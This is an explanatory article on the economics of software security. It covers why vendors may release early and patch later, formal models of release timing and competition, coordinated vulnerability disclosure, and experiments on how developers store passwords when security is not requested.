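# Market incentives to ship first and secure later in information technology

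## The argument that it pays to ship first and secure later

Security economics studies how incentives shape the security of computer systems. It starts from the observation that many systems fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses when protection fails. One of the field's oldest claims is that a vendor often gains more by releasing a product early with weak security and repairing it afterwards than by securing it first. A vendor here is any firm that makes and supplies software or connected devices (everyday products with a computer and a network connection, such as cameras or routers), even if it doesn't charge for them.

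The best-known version of this argument comes from *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge. Anderson argued that the so-called "Microsoft philosophy" of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it ..." is perfectly rational in many markets where moving first brings a large advantage. Cynics had attributed it to a moral failing in Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. Security consultants whose designs break often explain that the client wanted only as much security as a week and $10,000 would buy, and Anderson similarly thought that stupid management did not fully explain such choices.

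Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalled that about 17 people heard him present the paper that December. By June 2002 he and Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, had organised the first workshop on the subject. The argument has since become the standard account. Moore (2024), in a guide also titled *Security Economics*, repeats almost unchanged the claim that the market rewards firms for releasing products quickly and ignoring security until they dominate.

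### Why an early lead is worth so much

Anderson built the argument on three features of information technology markets. The first is the network effect, which makes a product, such as the telephone, more valuable to each user as more people use it. In software the effect is indirect. Once programmers began to believe that the PC would outsell Apple's Mac, they wrote for the PC first. The PC then had more programs, so more customers bought it. In Anderson's account, this loop drove the Mac out of most markets.

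The second feature is that the first copy of a program may cost millions and every further copy almost nothing. When sellers compete on price alone, the price falls towards the cost of one more copy. Anderson (2020), in the chapter *Economics* of his textbook *Security Engineering*, illustrates this with encyclopedias. The *Britannica* cost $1,600 for 32 volumes, Microsoft's *Encarta* then sold for $49.95, and Wikipedia is free. At such low prices, a newcomer struggles to recover its startup costs.

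A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to move to a rival product, and high switching costs produce lock-in. Anderson's textbook example is a firm with 100 employees, each using a $150 copy of Microsoft Office. Moving to a free alternative would save the firm $15,000. If retraining staff, converting files and other switching costs total less than that, the firm moves. If they total more, Microsoft can raise its price. Across all customers, this implies that the value of a software company equals the total switching costs of its customers, a result Anderson credits to Varian and the economist Carl Shapiro.

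Each feature on its own can favour a dominant firm, and the three together do so more strongly. Expectations speed up the process, because buyers who want compatibility choose the product they expect to win, which helps it win. A vendor that spends an extra half-year on security therefore risks losing more than half a year's sales. By then a rival may have an installed base of users who are unlikely to leave, and careful engineering alone will not win them over. Releasing a weak first version looks less risky, since later versions can fix its flaws.

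How far this argument holds is open to dispute. Anderson called his own account simplified in 2001, and his later examples both support and undermine it. Some 40 to 50 startups were building social networks in the mid-2000s before Facebook pulled ahead, so success there depended on outgrowing rivals rather than launching first. Myspace shows that network effects also work in reverse, since a site that starts losing users can quickly lose most of them. Lock-in can weaken too. The second edition of Anderson's textbook put the price of Office at $500. Then services such as Google Docs made it cheaper to leave, Microsoft had to cut its prices sharply, and by 2019 Anderson saw copies on sale from $59.99.

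### Why platform vendors put developers first

An operating system is a platform, a product on which other firms build theirs. *Smart and stupid networks* (Odlyzko, 1998) argues that a platform vendor needs to please the programmers who might write the next important application more than the mass of users, because users of a new technology do not know in advance what they will want from it. There was little demand for a web browser before two programmers wrote Mosaic, and the PC market needed spreadsheets to grow. Microsoft's victories over Apple and IBM owed much to winning programmers' support.

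Ordinary users lost time and were inconvenienced as a result. Odlyzko started from one industry analyst's guess that Windows 98 would halve the 26 minutes a week the analyst spent starting up and shutting down Windows 95. Thirteen minutes a week on each of 200 million PCs, at $15 an hour, comes to more than $33 billion a year, over twice Microsoft's annual revenue. One man's experience is weak evidence for a global total, but even if the estimate were several times too high, the cost to users would still be large. Odlyzko observed that this cost had not seriously worried Microsoft.

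Anderson applied Odlyzko's point about ease of use to security. An operating system that limits what each program may access is harder to write for, because the programmer has to work within the limits, request permissions and handle refusals. Mandatory security would therefore "subtract value" from a platform whose vendor is still trying to attract developers. Anderson used this argument to explain why Windows 95 had little protection and why most applications bypassed the access controls in Windows NT. In his 2020 chapter, he argues more bluntly that a rational vendor in a race for dominance lets every application run with full control of the machine until the vendor's own position is safe. The vendor may then add security, but is tempted to design it so that customers find it harder to leave.

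Vendors also tend to pass work they would rather not do to users. While competing for the browser market in the mid-1990s, Microsoft and Netscape both adopted SSL, an encryption system that leaves each user to judge whether to trust a website's certificate. Phishing attacks exploited this. A competing design would have made banks issue a certificate to every customer who wanted to shop online, which would have cost too much. Anderson thinks the choice made perfect sense for the firms at the time but left the world with an insecure way of paying by card online.

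### Losses that fall on others, and quality that buyers cannot see

Vendors hurry because they are racing their competitors. Anderson drew on two standard market failures to explain why insecurity costs a hurried vendor so little.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose choice causes it. In early 2000, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson reports Varian's explanation that a user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect herself, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using her machine against Amazon or Microsoft. The sums are illustrative, and *Information Security Economics*, by Anderson and Moore, gives the same example with $20. The harm is an externality because the person who could cheaply prevent it does not suffer it.

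The vendor of the software on her machine is in a similar position. When attackers exploit a flaw in the software, the losses fall partly on the vendor, partly on its customers and partly on strangers, such as the owners of the flooded website. The vendor's share of the losses is λ, a fraction between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.1 and $2 million of extra work before release would prevent $10 million of losses, the work is well worth doing for society as a whole. But it would save the vendor only $1 million, which is less than it costs, so the vendor has no financial reason to do it.

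Companies that hold other people's data have the same incentive. Moore cites the American credit bureau Equifax, whose breach in 2017 exposed the credit reports of 143 million people. Much of the potential harm was to others: those people, banks and healthcare organisations at greater risk of fraud, and the US government, whose employees with security clearances were among those affected.

Vendors could end up bearing some of their customers' losses if customers knew which products were risky and paid less for them. The other market failure, hidden quality, prevents this. Anderson explained it with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each, are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of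 a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons are left on the market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

Unlike a used-car seller, a software vendor decides how good its product will be. If buyers cannot tell a secure program from an insecure one, a vendor that pays for security cannot charge for it, and does better to spend the money on things buyers can judge, such as a better interface or a lower price. Anderson and Moore think the situation is sometimes worse than a market for lemons, because even the vendor does not know how secure its software is.

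Anderson was sceptical of independent testing, the obvious remedy, at least as practised under the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of products. Under that scheme, the vendor pays for the evaluation and can look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson had been involved in about six disputed cases and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them. That is one expert's experience, and disputed cases are not a fair sample of all evaluations, but the incentive he described is clear.

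### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and disclosure

The second half of the slogan, getting it right by version 3, depends on repair. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and vendors deal with security flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, that is, to make a system do what its security rules forbid. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability in an attack. A patch is a change, issued after release, that removes a vulnerability. Disclosure means making a vulnerability public, whether or not a patch is available.

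A vendor repairs a product once by releasing a patch, but each installed copy stays vulnerable until someone updates it. CERT/CC distinguishes the product (such as Windows 10) from the instance (such as one particular server running Windows 10).

In October 2026, for example, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs on a large share of the world's web servers, patched two critical vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out. After the release, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had arrived. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that mass activity began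 shortly after the release and that many servers run outdated versions.

Timing is the hard part of disclosure. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds the flaw reports it privately, the vendor prepares a fix during an agreed period of silence (an embargo), and then the parties publish. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), issued by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, warns against long embargoes. Attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. Fixing a flaw silently also works badly, because far fewer users install a fix when nobody has explained what it is for. But publicity helps attackers too, since they often work out an exploit by studying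 the patch, as Anderson and Moore point out. Disclosure therefore makes users who update quickly safer but may leave the rest worse off than before.

### The five conditions

Anderson did not set out his premises as a list. Taken apart, the argument that shipping first pays rests on five factual claims:

1. Being early wins lasting market share.
2. Buyers cannot see security or will not pay for it.
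3. Most losses from a security failure fall on others than the vendor.
4. Repair after release is cheap for the vendor and works well enough.
5. More competition makes vendors do less before release.

Condition 1 gives vendors a reason to hurry. If customers could switch easily, a vendor that shipped a few months late would lose only a few months' sales. Conditions 2 and 3 together keep insecurity from costing the vendor much. Where buyers can judge security, a vendor pays for its customers' expected losses through lower sales, even if no court makes it pay. But losses to third parties aren't reflected in the price, however well informed the buyers are.

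The words "well enough" in condition 4 are ambiguous. A vendor needs repair to work only well enough to keep its customers, but the public needs most installed copies to receive the patch before attackers reach them, which is a much stricter standard. Condition 4 can therefore hold for the vendor's finances and fail for everyone else, in which case the business argument for shipping first gets stronger.

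Condition 5 is the least certain of the five on theoretical grounds. Rivals create the race, but they also give dissatisfied customers somewhere to go. Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, works out a model in which the second effect wins. Two platforms with network effects each choose how intensively to defend themselves, while users and hackers divide themselves between the two. A successful attack compromises the benefits that users get from the network, so good defence attracts users. In this model a platform's market share rises with its security, stronger defence by one platform gives the other a reason to strengthen its own, and two platforms can survive side by side where network effects alone might have produced a monopoly. (More defence is not always better, though, because a larger market share also draws more hackers.)

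These results conflict with conditions 1, 2 and 5. But they assume that users respond to how well each platform defends itself, and under condition 2 real buyers mostly can't or won't. The platforms in Arce's model also choose how hard to defend but not when to release. The model therefore gives good reason to think that competition can favour security where buyers can tell which platform is more secure, but it doesn't show how often they can.

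Different conditions require different kinds of evidence. Economic models can show whether the five conditions together produce the behaviour, but not whether any of them holds in a real market. Experiments and surveys with buyers and developers test condition 2. Share prices after a disclosure give some idea of how much of the loss reaches the vendor, which is condition 3. How long vendors take to issue patches and users take to install them is relevant to condition 4, and comparisons between vendors with many rivals and vendors with few are relevant to condition 5. Case histories can provide evidence on condition 1, but people mostly write the histories of winners. Changes in law are especially useful because they can raise the vendor's share of losses while leaving much else in the market unchanged.

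The same five questions apply to companies that train and release large AI models, with safety in place of security. Does an early release win users who stay? Can customers judge how safe a model is, and will they pay for safety? Who bears the harm when a model fails? How well can a developer fix a model already in use? Do developers with more rivals test less before release?

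## Economic models of when to release and how much to secure

A vendor with a working but lightly tested product must decide how many more months to spend looking for vulnerabilities before releasing it. Waiting reduces sales, and attacks on the remaining flaws cost money. The example below uses made-up figures, but it expresses most of the argument for shipping first in one formula.

Let t be the delay in months and d what each month of delay costs the vendor. An immediate release would lead to expected losses of F from attacks, and the vendor would bear λF of them. Testing finds the easy flaws first, so suppose that after t months the expected losses have fallen to F·e^(−kt), where k measures how fast testing works. The vendor wants the t that minimises

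d·t + λF·e^(−kt)

One more month of testing costs d and saves the vendor roughly λkF·e^(−kt), an amount that shrinks as flaws get harder to find. The vendor should stop when the saving has dropped to d, which happens at

t* = ln(λkF/d)/k

If the result is negative, even the first month of testing costs more than it saves, and the vendor should release at once. The table uses F = $100 million and k = 0.25, so each month of testing removes about 22% of the remaining expected losses.

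| Whose costs count | Cost of a month's delay | Share of losses counted | Best delay | Expected losses left at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor that bears all losses | $2m | 1 | 10.1 months | $8m |
| Vendor that bears a fifth | $2m | 0.2 | 3.7 months | $40m |
| Same vendor, with a rival close behind | $5m | 0.2 | 0 | $100m |
| Society as a whole | $10m | 1 | 3.7 months | $40m |

A vendor that bears a fifth of the losses ships more than six months earlier than one that bears them all. Either vendor expects to pay $8 million for attacks, but the earlier release costs customers and third parties another $32 million. If a rival raises the cost of waiting to $5 million a month, the vendor that bears a fifth of the losses ships immediately. The vendor that bears them all would cut its delay by the same number of months but still test for 6.4 months, so competition does the most damage when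 a vendor already planned to test only briefly.

The last row makes it harder to show that vendors release too early, because it counts what people lose while a useful product stays off the market. The vendor bears only the part of that loss that it would have collected as revenue. If society loses $10 million for each month without the product, the best delay for society is 3.7 months, the same delay that the vendor with λ = 0.2 chooses. The two match because this vendor bears a fifth of the losses from attacks and a fifth of the cost of delay. If it had to pay for every attack while still capturing only a fifth of the product's value, it would wait 10.1 months, much longer than is best for society.

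A rival changes this balance because delay now costs the vendor more, as customers would buy the rival's product instead. Since those customers still get a product, society loses no more from the delay than before, and may well lose less, but the vendor now ships at once.

A short delay can also reflect good engineering. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) quotes figures of 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code at organisations with the least mature development processes and 1.05 at those with the most mature. If F fell in the same proportion, to $14 million, a vendor that bore all the losses would need only 2.2 months of testing.

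### Patches cost the same however many copies exist

The formula leaves out patching. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a vendor that chooses both when to release and how much to invest in patching afterwards. They found that the two choices reinforce each other, so a vendor that can patch well can enter the market earlier.

Their main point is that a software vendor with more customers has more reason to pay for patching, because patching is a fixed cost. The vendor pays to write the patch, but sending it to a million more customers costs almost nothing. A carmaker that recalls a model, by contrast, pays for every car it repairs.

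Suppose the made-up vendor with λ = 0.2 can spend $5 million on a patching team that would prevent half of the losses after release. With the team, its best delay drops from 3.7 months to 0.9, and it saves about $5.5 million before paying the team, so the team is just worth having. In a market a tenth of the size, d and F are both a tenth as large, so the best delay without patching is still 3.7 months. But the team would save only $0.55 million and still cost $5 million. The vendor in the smaller market therefore does without the team and tests for 3.7 months before release, instead of 0.9.

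In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora and colleagues find that a software monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. The monopolist keeps its price high and so sells fewer copies than would be socially best. With fewer copies to spread the cost of patching over, it relies more on testing before release, and users who would rather have a buggy product sooner have to wait. The monopolist still ships with more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods would, and then spends more on support.

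Arora and colleagues found that when two firms compete, the one offering customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, and its product starts out with more bugs. Its customers are still better off because they can use the product sooner and get better patches. This supports condition 5, since competition reduces what the vendor does before release. But the monopolist was waiting too long, so some of that reduction is an improvement.

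How far this applies to security depends on whom the bugs harm. Customers who expect crashes will pay less for the product, so the vendor bears at least some of their harm, but harm to people who didn't buy it doesn't lower the price. The more the bugs hurt those people, the weaker the case that the vendor waits too long to release.

Early release also turns customers into testers. In August and Niculescu's model, the firm's staff look for bugs until the release date, and users find them after that. Each remaining bug turns up faster as the number of users grows, so users of a popular product can soon find bugs faster than the firm's testers did. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, wrote in 2002 that error reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in Office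 XP with a single update.

But the firm also loses goodwill in proportion to the number of bugs times the number of users, and it pays to process their reports. August and Niculescu show that a firm should sometimes release later when its customers report more errors. This is true of a firm with immature processes and high processing costs, presumably because many reports about a very buggy product are expensive to handle. User reports are also less useful for finding vulnerabilities than for finding crashes, because many vulnerabilities cause no trouble until they are found by attackers, who don't report them.

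### Competing for users who pay nothing

Browsers are free, and their makers earn money from search advertising. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, used a model and ten years of browser patches to study how the number of competitors affects security in such a market.

Each of n firms picks a level of security s. A fraction B of all users are loyal and never switch, either because they know too little about the alternatives or because moving is a nuisance. The firms divide the other users in proportion to their security, so a firm that supplies a third of the total security in the market gets a third of them. If each user brings in revenue a, security costs φs²/2, the firm's own loyal users make up a fraction b of the market, and S is the sum of all the firms' security levels, the firm's profit is

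a·[b + (1−B)·s/S] − φs²/2

Raising s a little brings in extra revenue of a(1−B)(S−s)/S² and adds φs to costs. The firm keeps going until the two are equal. When all firms choose the same level, S = ns, and the equation becomes a(1−B)(n−1)/(n²s) = φs. Solving for s gives

s* = √((1−B)·((n−1)/n²)·a/φ)

With no loyal users and a/φ = 1, each firm chooses a security level of 0.50 when there are two firms, 0.43 when there are four and 0.30 when there are ten. Each firm chooses less security when it has more competitors because a firm with a small market share gains little by being slightly better. If two firms split the market equally and one improves its security by 1%, it gains about a quarter of a percentage point of market share, while one firm among ten gains less than a tenth of a point from the same improvement.

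In Jo's model, a monopolist chooses zero security. Everyone needs a browser and nobody pays for one, so better security brings the monopolist no new users and no higher price. The model also leaves out any direct harm to the vendor from an attack, which amounts to setting λ to zero. Real monopolists do suffer when attackers break in, so the exact zero is a result of these assumptions and not a prediction about them. But a vendor whose users have no alternative still can't gain users by protecting them.

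Loyal users reduce security in the same way. If half of all users are loyal, two firms each choose a security level of 0.35 instead of 0.50. Jo then considers a dominant firm that has almost all of the market's loyal users. The larger its share, the fewer users it could gain or lose by changing its security, and the less it invests. In Jo's model, dominance is itself a reason to neglect security, even if there was never a race for it, whereas Anderson thought that a vendor might add security once it had won that race.

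### When firms charge prices, and when they sell advertising

The vendors in Jo's model all give their product away. De Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, compared such vendors with ones that charge a price, and found that whether vendors charge can determine whether they provide too little security or too much.

In their model two firms offer somewhat different products, and hackers prefer the firm with more customers because there is more to steal. Each firm chooses σ, the share of its vulnerabilities that it fixes. A firm with a share n of the customers can expect h(1−σ)²n successful attacks, where h is what a hacker gains per customer. The term (1−σ) is squared because protection defeats some attacks and discourages hackers from trying others. Each successful attack costs the firm Δ and each of its customers L. A fraction µ of customers are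 savvy, meaning they can see σ and take the risk into account. The rest ignore the risk but lose the same amount when an attack succeeds.

If c measures how expensive security is, the best level for society is

σ = h(L+2Δ) / (2c + h(L+2Δ))

and two firms that compete on price each choose

σ = h(4Δ−µL) / (6c + h(4Δ−µL))

The second is always lower. The next table illustrates the gap when h, L, Δ and c are all 1. For the advertising-funded firms, whose choice has no such simple formula, revenue per user is 3 and the strength of customers' preference between the two products (net of any network effect) is 1.

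| Share of savvy customers (µ) | Firms that charge a price | Advertising-funded firms | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In the column for firms that charge a price, security is surprisingly worse when buyers can judge it and when customers face bigger losses. If every customer is savvy and the loss L doubles from 1 to 2, the best level of security for society rises from 0.60 to 0.67, but the firms cut theirs from 0.33 to 0.25.

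De Cornière and Taylor trace this to price competition. When products are insecure, a firm that wins more customers by cutting its price also becomes a bigger target. Savvy customers know this, so a price cut attracts fewer of them, and neither firm has much reason to make one. Better security makes price cuts more effective at attracting customers. It also makes each extra customer less risky to serve, which gives the firm another reason to cut its price, and its rival then follows. Both firms foresee the lower prices and hold back on security. They also ignore part of their customers' losses, as the simpler externality argument predicts.

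The effect disappears for ordinary kinds of quality. When de Cornière and Taylor replaced security with a feature that makes the product nicer to use, firms invested more as more customers could see it. They also considered a version in which each firm could attract new customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. If these made up enough of the customers a firm could win, a larger share of informed buyers raised security, although it still stayed below the best level. The odd result about informed buyers therefore applies to mature markets, where firms mostly take customers from each other.

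Advertising-funded firms have no prices to protect. Each user is worth a fixed sum to them, and they invest in security to win savvy users from their rival. With the numbers in the table, the firms overinvest when more than about 37% of users are savvy, because some of their effort only moves users from one firm to the other, which benefits the winning firm but not society. De Cornière and Taylor doubt that this is common, because most users of advertising-funded consumer products know little about security. They therefore expect overinvestment only where the products are very similar.

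The benchmark also counts only the losses of the two firms and their customers. If attacks harm others too, the best level of security for society is higher than 0.60, and a level that looks excessive may be about right.

The best fine also depends on how firms earn their money. In the example, a breached firm's customers lose a total of 0.5, since each firm serves half the market. If customers receive no compensation, the fine that brings price-charging firms up to the best level of security is 1.25 when no customers are savvy and 1.5 when all are. That is two and a half to three times the harm to customers, because the fine also has to outweigh the firms' wish to avoid a price war. For advertising-funded firms, the best fine never exceeds the customers' combined loss. A fine of 0.5, paid to the customers as compensation, produces the best level of security. Fully compensated customers no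 longer care which firm is safer, so the firms stop using security to win them from each other. A fine without compensation can't correct overinvestment, since it would have to be negative.

Customers can weaken the effect of a fine. When firms do more about security, savvy customers take fewer precautions of their own, such as encrypting their data. In one version of the model, where most customers are savvy, they cut back so much that a small fine increases the total damage.

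### Users who don't patch, and software that the vendor runs

Most of these models assume that releasing a patch fixes the product, but users have to spend time installing it, and companies often have to test it first in case it breaks something. Suppose that patching costs a firm $20 in staff time and prevents $15 of its own expected losses, plus $30 of other people's because its computer can't pass on an infection. The firm won't patch, even though patching would prevent $45 of expected losses in all. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, such decisions raise the risk for everyone on the network and so make the software less valuable.

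The vendor therefore has some reason to help. *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, a 2006 paper by Terrence August and Tunay Tunca, compares leaving patching up to users, requiring it, paying users a rebate for it, and taxing use of the software. For commercial software with high security risks and high patching costs, the rebate works best for both society and the vendor's profit. In the made-up case above, a rebate of more than $5 would persuade the firm to patch.

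August, Dao and Kim (2018) model a scheme in which customers pay for the right to decide when to install updates, and those who accept automatic updates get a discount. Customers who mainly want a low price then let the vendor patch for them. The scheme can raise both security and profit, although society can still end up worse off.

*Patching the Cloud* (2015) models a vendor that runs its software on its own servers, so nobody else has to install anything. In the model, this vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. It also makes more profit. The earlier release contradicts the formula for t*, by which the hosting vendor should release later because it bears more of the cost when something goes wrong and so has a higher λ.

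Under the formula, this could happen if moving to hosted software raises d as well as λ, because the vendor earns more from each month on the market. If λ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while d triples from $2 million to $6 million, the best delay falls from 3.7 months to 2.0. Shifting losses onto a vendor therefore makes it more careful only if the rest of its business stays roughly the same.

In that model, hosted software has more defects left after patching than traditional software, but possibly still fewer than would be best for society. As with Arora's monopolist, software released early with more flaws does not necessarily have more than the socially best number.

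### Does competition make vendors do less?

The models disagree most about condition 5, the claim that more competition makes vendors do less before release.

| Model | Effect of more competition | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Earlier release, more bugs at first, more patching | Patches have a fixed cost, and customers value having the product early |
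| Jo | A second firm raises security; each further one lowers it | Users pay nothing and divide themselves by relative security |
| De Cornière and Taylor, firms that charge a price | A second firm lowers security; a third raises it | Better security leads rivals to cut prices |
| De Cornière and Taylor, advertising-funded firms | Two firms invest more than one | Revenue per user is fixed, and some users can see security |
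| Arce | Better defence by one platform leads the other to improve too | Users respond to how well each platform protects them |

The models disagree about what happens when a market goes from two equal firms to three. In Jo's model, each firm's security falls from 0.50 to 0.47. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, security rises among firms that charge a price, because a firm with two rivals has less influence on either one's prices. The models differ even more on monopoly. Jo's monopolist provides no security, while de Cornière and Taylor's price-charging monopolist provides exactly the right amount, at least when the product is valuable enough that everyone buys it. To keep the savvy customers, that monopolist has to lower its price by whatever they expect to lose from attacks, so it counts those losses as its own.

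Both monopolists spend on security as long as the spending brings in revenue. They differ only in whether they can charge more for a safer product. The number of competitors a vendor has is therefore of little use in predicting its security spending unless we also know how it earns its money.

Buyers' ability to see how secure a product is matters just as much. *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (Arce, 2019) describes a 2018 model in which the ratio of two platforms' market shares equals the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. A platform that is a quarter as vulnerable as its rival therefore gets twice as many users. That is a large reward, but only if users know which platform is less vulnerable. The paper also describes a model of online shops by Liao and Chen, in which early investment in security works like a first-mover advantage because customers abandon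 shops that prove insecure. Under that assumption, the advantage goes to whoever secures first, the reverse of Anderson's argument.

Hackers' preferences can also determine whether a dominant platform keeps its lead. Garcia, Sun and Shen (2014), whose work Arce reviews, model two platforms competing over time. If hackers care little about a platform's size, the dominant platform can use better security to stay dominant. If they care a lot, defending the large platform becomes expensive, and the smaller one catches up with lower prices and better security.

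Because hackers prefer large targets, breach counts can be a misleading measure of security when testing these models against data. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, when customers see little difference between the two firms' products, one firm ends up with better security, a lower price and more customers. It is also more likely to suffer a breach, because its size attracts enough extra attacks to outweigh its better security.

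Most of the models in the table don't include a release date. The firms in Jo's model and in de Cornière and Taylor's, and the platforms in Arce's, choose a level of security for a product already on the market. Only the model by Arora and colleagues lets competing firms decide when to ship. Its result fits condition 5, but the monopolist in the model already waits too long, so the competitors don't necessarily ship too soon.

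## Experiments and surveys with developers and buyers

Condition 2 is that buyers cannot see security or will not pay for it. Researchers can test this by experiment because it concerns how people behave. Some have hired programmers without mentioning security, then examined the security of the code they delivered. Others have offered shoppers devices with and without security labels and asked what they would pay.

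### What programmers deliver when nobody mentions security

A website that stores passwords as plain text exposes all of them to anyone who steals its database. The standard protection is to store the output of a hash function, which turns a password into a string that nobody can feasibly turn back. At each login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored string. A good design also mixes a random value (a salt) into each password, so two users with the same password get different strings, and uses a deliberately slow function to hinder guessing.

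Researchers at the University of Bonn have used the same password storage task in a series of experiments, beginning with 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017). In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) extended the sample to 40 students, each paid €100. The students had up to eight hours to write the registration function for a university social network. Half were told to store the passwords securely, while the other half thought the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use. Twelve of the 20 students told to store passwords securely achieved some level of security. None of the others did, though two tried and gave up.

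Of the 28 students who failed to store passwords securely, 15 said they would have stored them securely for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hiring 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. Only one suspected a study, and the team left him out of the statistics. They later repeated the experiment in *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) with freelancers who knew it was research, and the results were much the same.

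| Participants | Secure without being asked | Secure when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

The freelancer figures in the 2019 experiment are for first submissions. The students' excuse looks weak, since freelancers who believed real users would depend on their code mostly left security out too. Several freelancers said the client should have put security in the requirements. Thirty claimed in a questionnaire afterwards that they store passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure version.

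In *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina (2020) gave a similar task to 36 company developers, who submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students. But the instruction still made a significant difference to what they delivered.

Higher pay made less difference than asking for security. Naiakshina and colleagues offered some freelancers €100 and others €200, though everyone eventually received €200. At the higher price, 11 of 22 first submissions were secure, compared with 6 of 20 at the lower price. With so few participants, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22), but the experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of pay.

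Pay did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned secure storage, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200. When it didn't, 12 of 18 accepted €100. Freelancers seem to treat security as extra work to be paid for separately. When asked to add it, one wanted another €20 for what he called a couple of hours' work.

### What the client cannot check

The same experiment shows how little an ordinary client can tell about whether passwords are stored securely. When a freelancer delivered plain-text passwords, the fake start-up asked for secure storage and then accepted anything that looked scrambled, as a client who knew nothing about security might. Of the eighteen freelancers who received this request, twelve switched to hashing. Three encrypted the passwords, which anyone with the key can undo. The other three used Base64, which rewrites text in a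 different set of characters and needs no key to reverse. One of the Base64 users thought his version was "very tough to decrypt".

Many of the hashed versions were weak as well. By the end, 29 of the 43 freelancers were hashing passwords, but ten of those used MD5, an outdated function. Only 11 of the 43 final versions scored 6 out of 7 on the researchers' scale, which they treat as the industry standard. As in a market for lemons, a client who could not read the code would have paid the same for any of them, but here some of the sellers didn't know their code was insecure either.

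*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) describes an experiment with 138 developers in which many of those who stored passwords badly believed they were following best practice. Making developers write a specification first helped only a little.

Better tools seem to help more. Half of the students used Spring, a programming framework with secure password storage built in, and the other half had to assemble their own. Among those who achieved any security, all but one of the Spring users scored 6, while the others ranged from 2 to 6. Every student who succeeded had copied the code, so the people who write frameworks and tutorials strongly influence how secure other people's products are.

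Developers have since begun copying from AI assistants too. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024. They gave each participant an instruction to use AI, an instruction to store passwords securely, both, or neither. Four of the five students with both instructions stored passwords securely, and none of the five with neither did. One student who had only the AI instruction followed all of ChatGPT's advice except a recommendation, in the middle of the reply, to use a good hash function.

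Asking the freelancers for security still significantly improved the results, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken the effect. The experiment used assistants from 2023 and 2024, which are well out of date, so it is poor evidence of what code current ones would write. It is better evidence about the people using them, who often left security out unless the task required it.

The practical lesson for buyers who want security is to ask for it explicitly and have someone competent check the result. Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022), in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, note that clients without a technical background rarely even ask for it. No client gave the freelancers a deadline, so pressure to release early can't explain why they left security out. Some insecurity would therefore remain even in a market where nobody gained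 by releasing early.

### Would a label make buyers pay?

A trustworthy label is the standard remedy for a market for lemons. If owners of good used cars could cheaply prove that their cars were good, they could charge what the cars were worth. Buyers would then assume that a car without proof was probably a lemon and offer only a lemon's price, so in theory the label needn't be compulsory.

For security labels on connected devices to work, buyers have to care about security, understand the label and be suspicious of products without one. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) tested three kinds of label in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, and Blythe, Johnson and Manning asked people what they would pay for more secure devices in *What is security worth to consumers?*. Both papers concluded that consumers would pay more, but neither study required participants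 to spend any money.

People tend to overstate how much they would pay for security when a survey asks them, a problem that economists call hypothetical bias. Someone who says they would pay $20 more for a safer camera sounds sensible and doesn't have to spend the money. The question also draws attention to security, which in a shop competes with price, picture quality and special offers.

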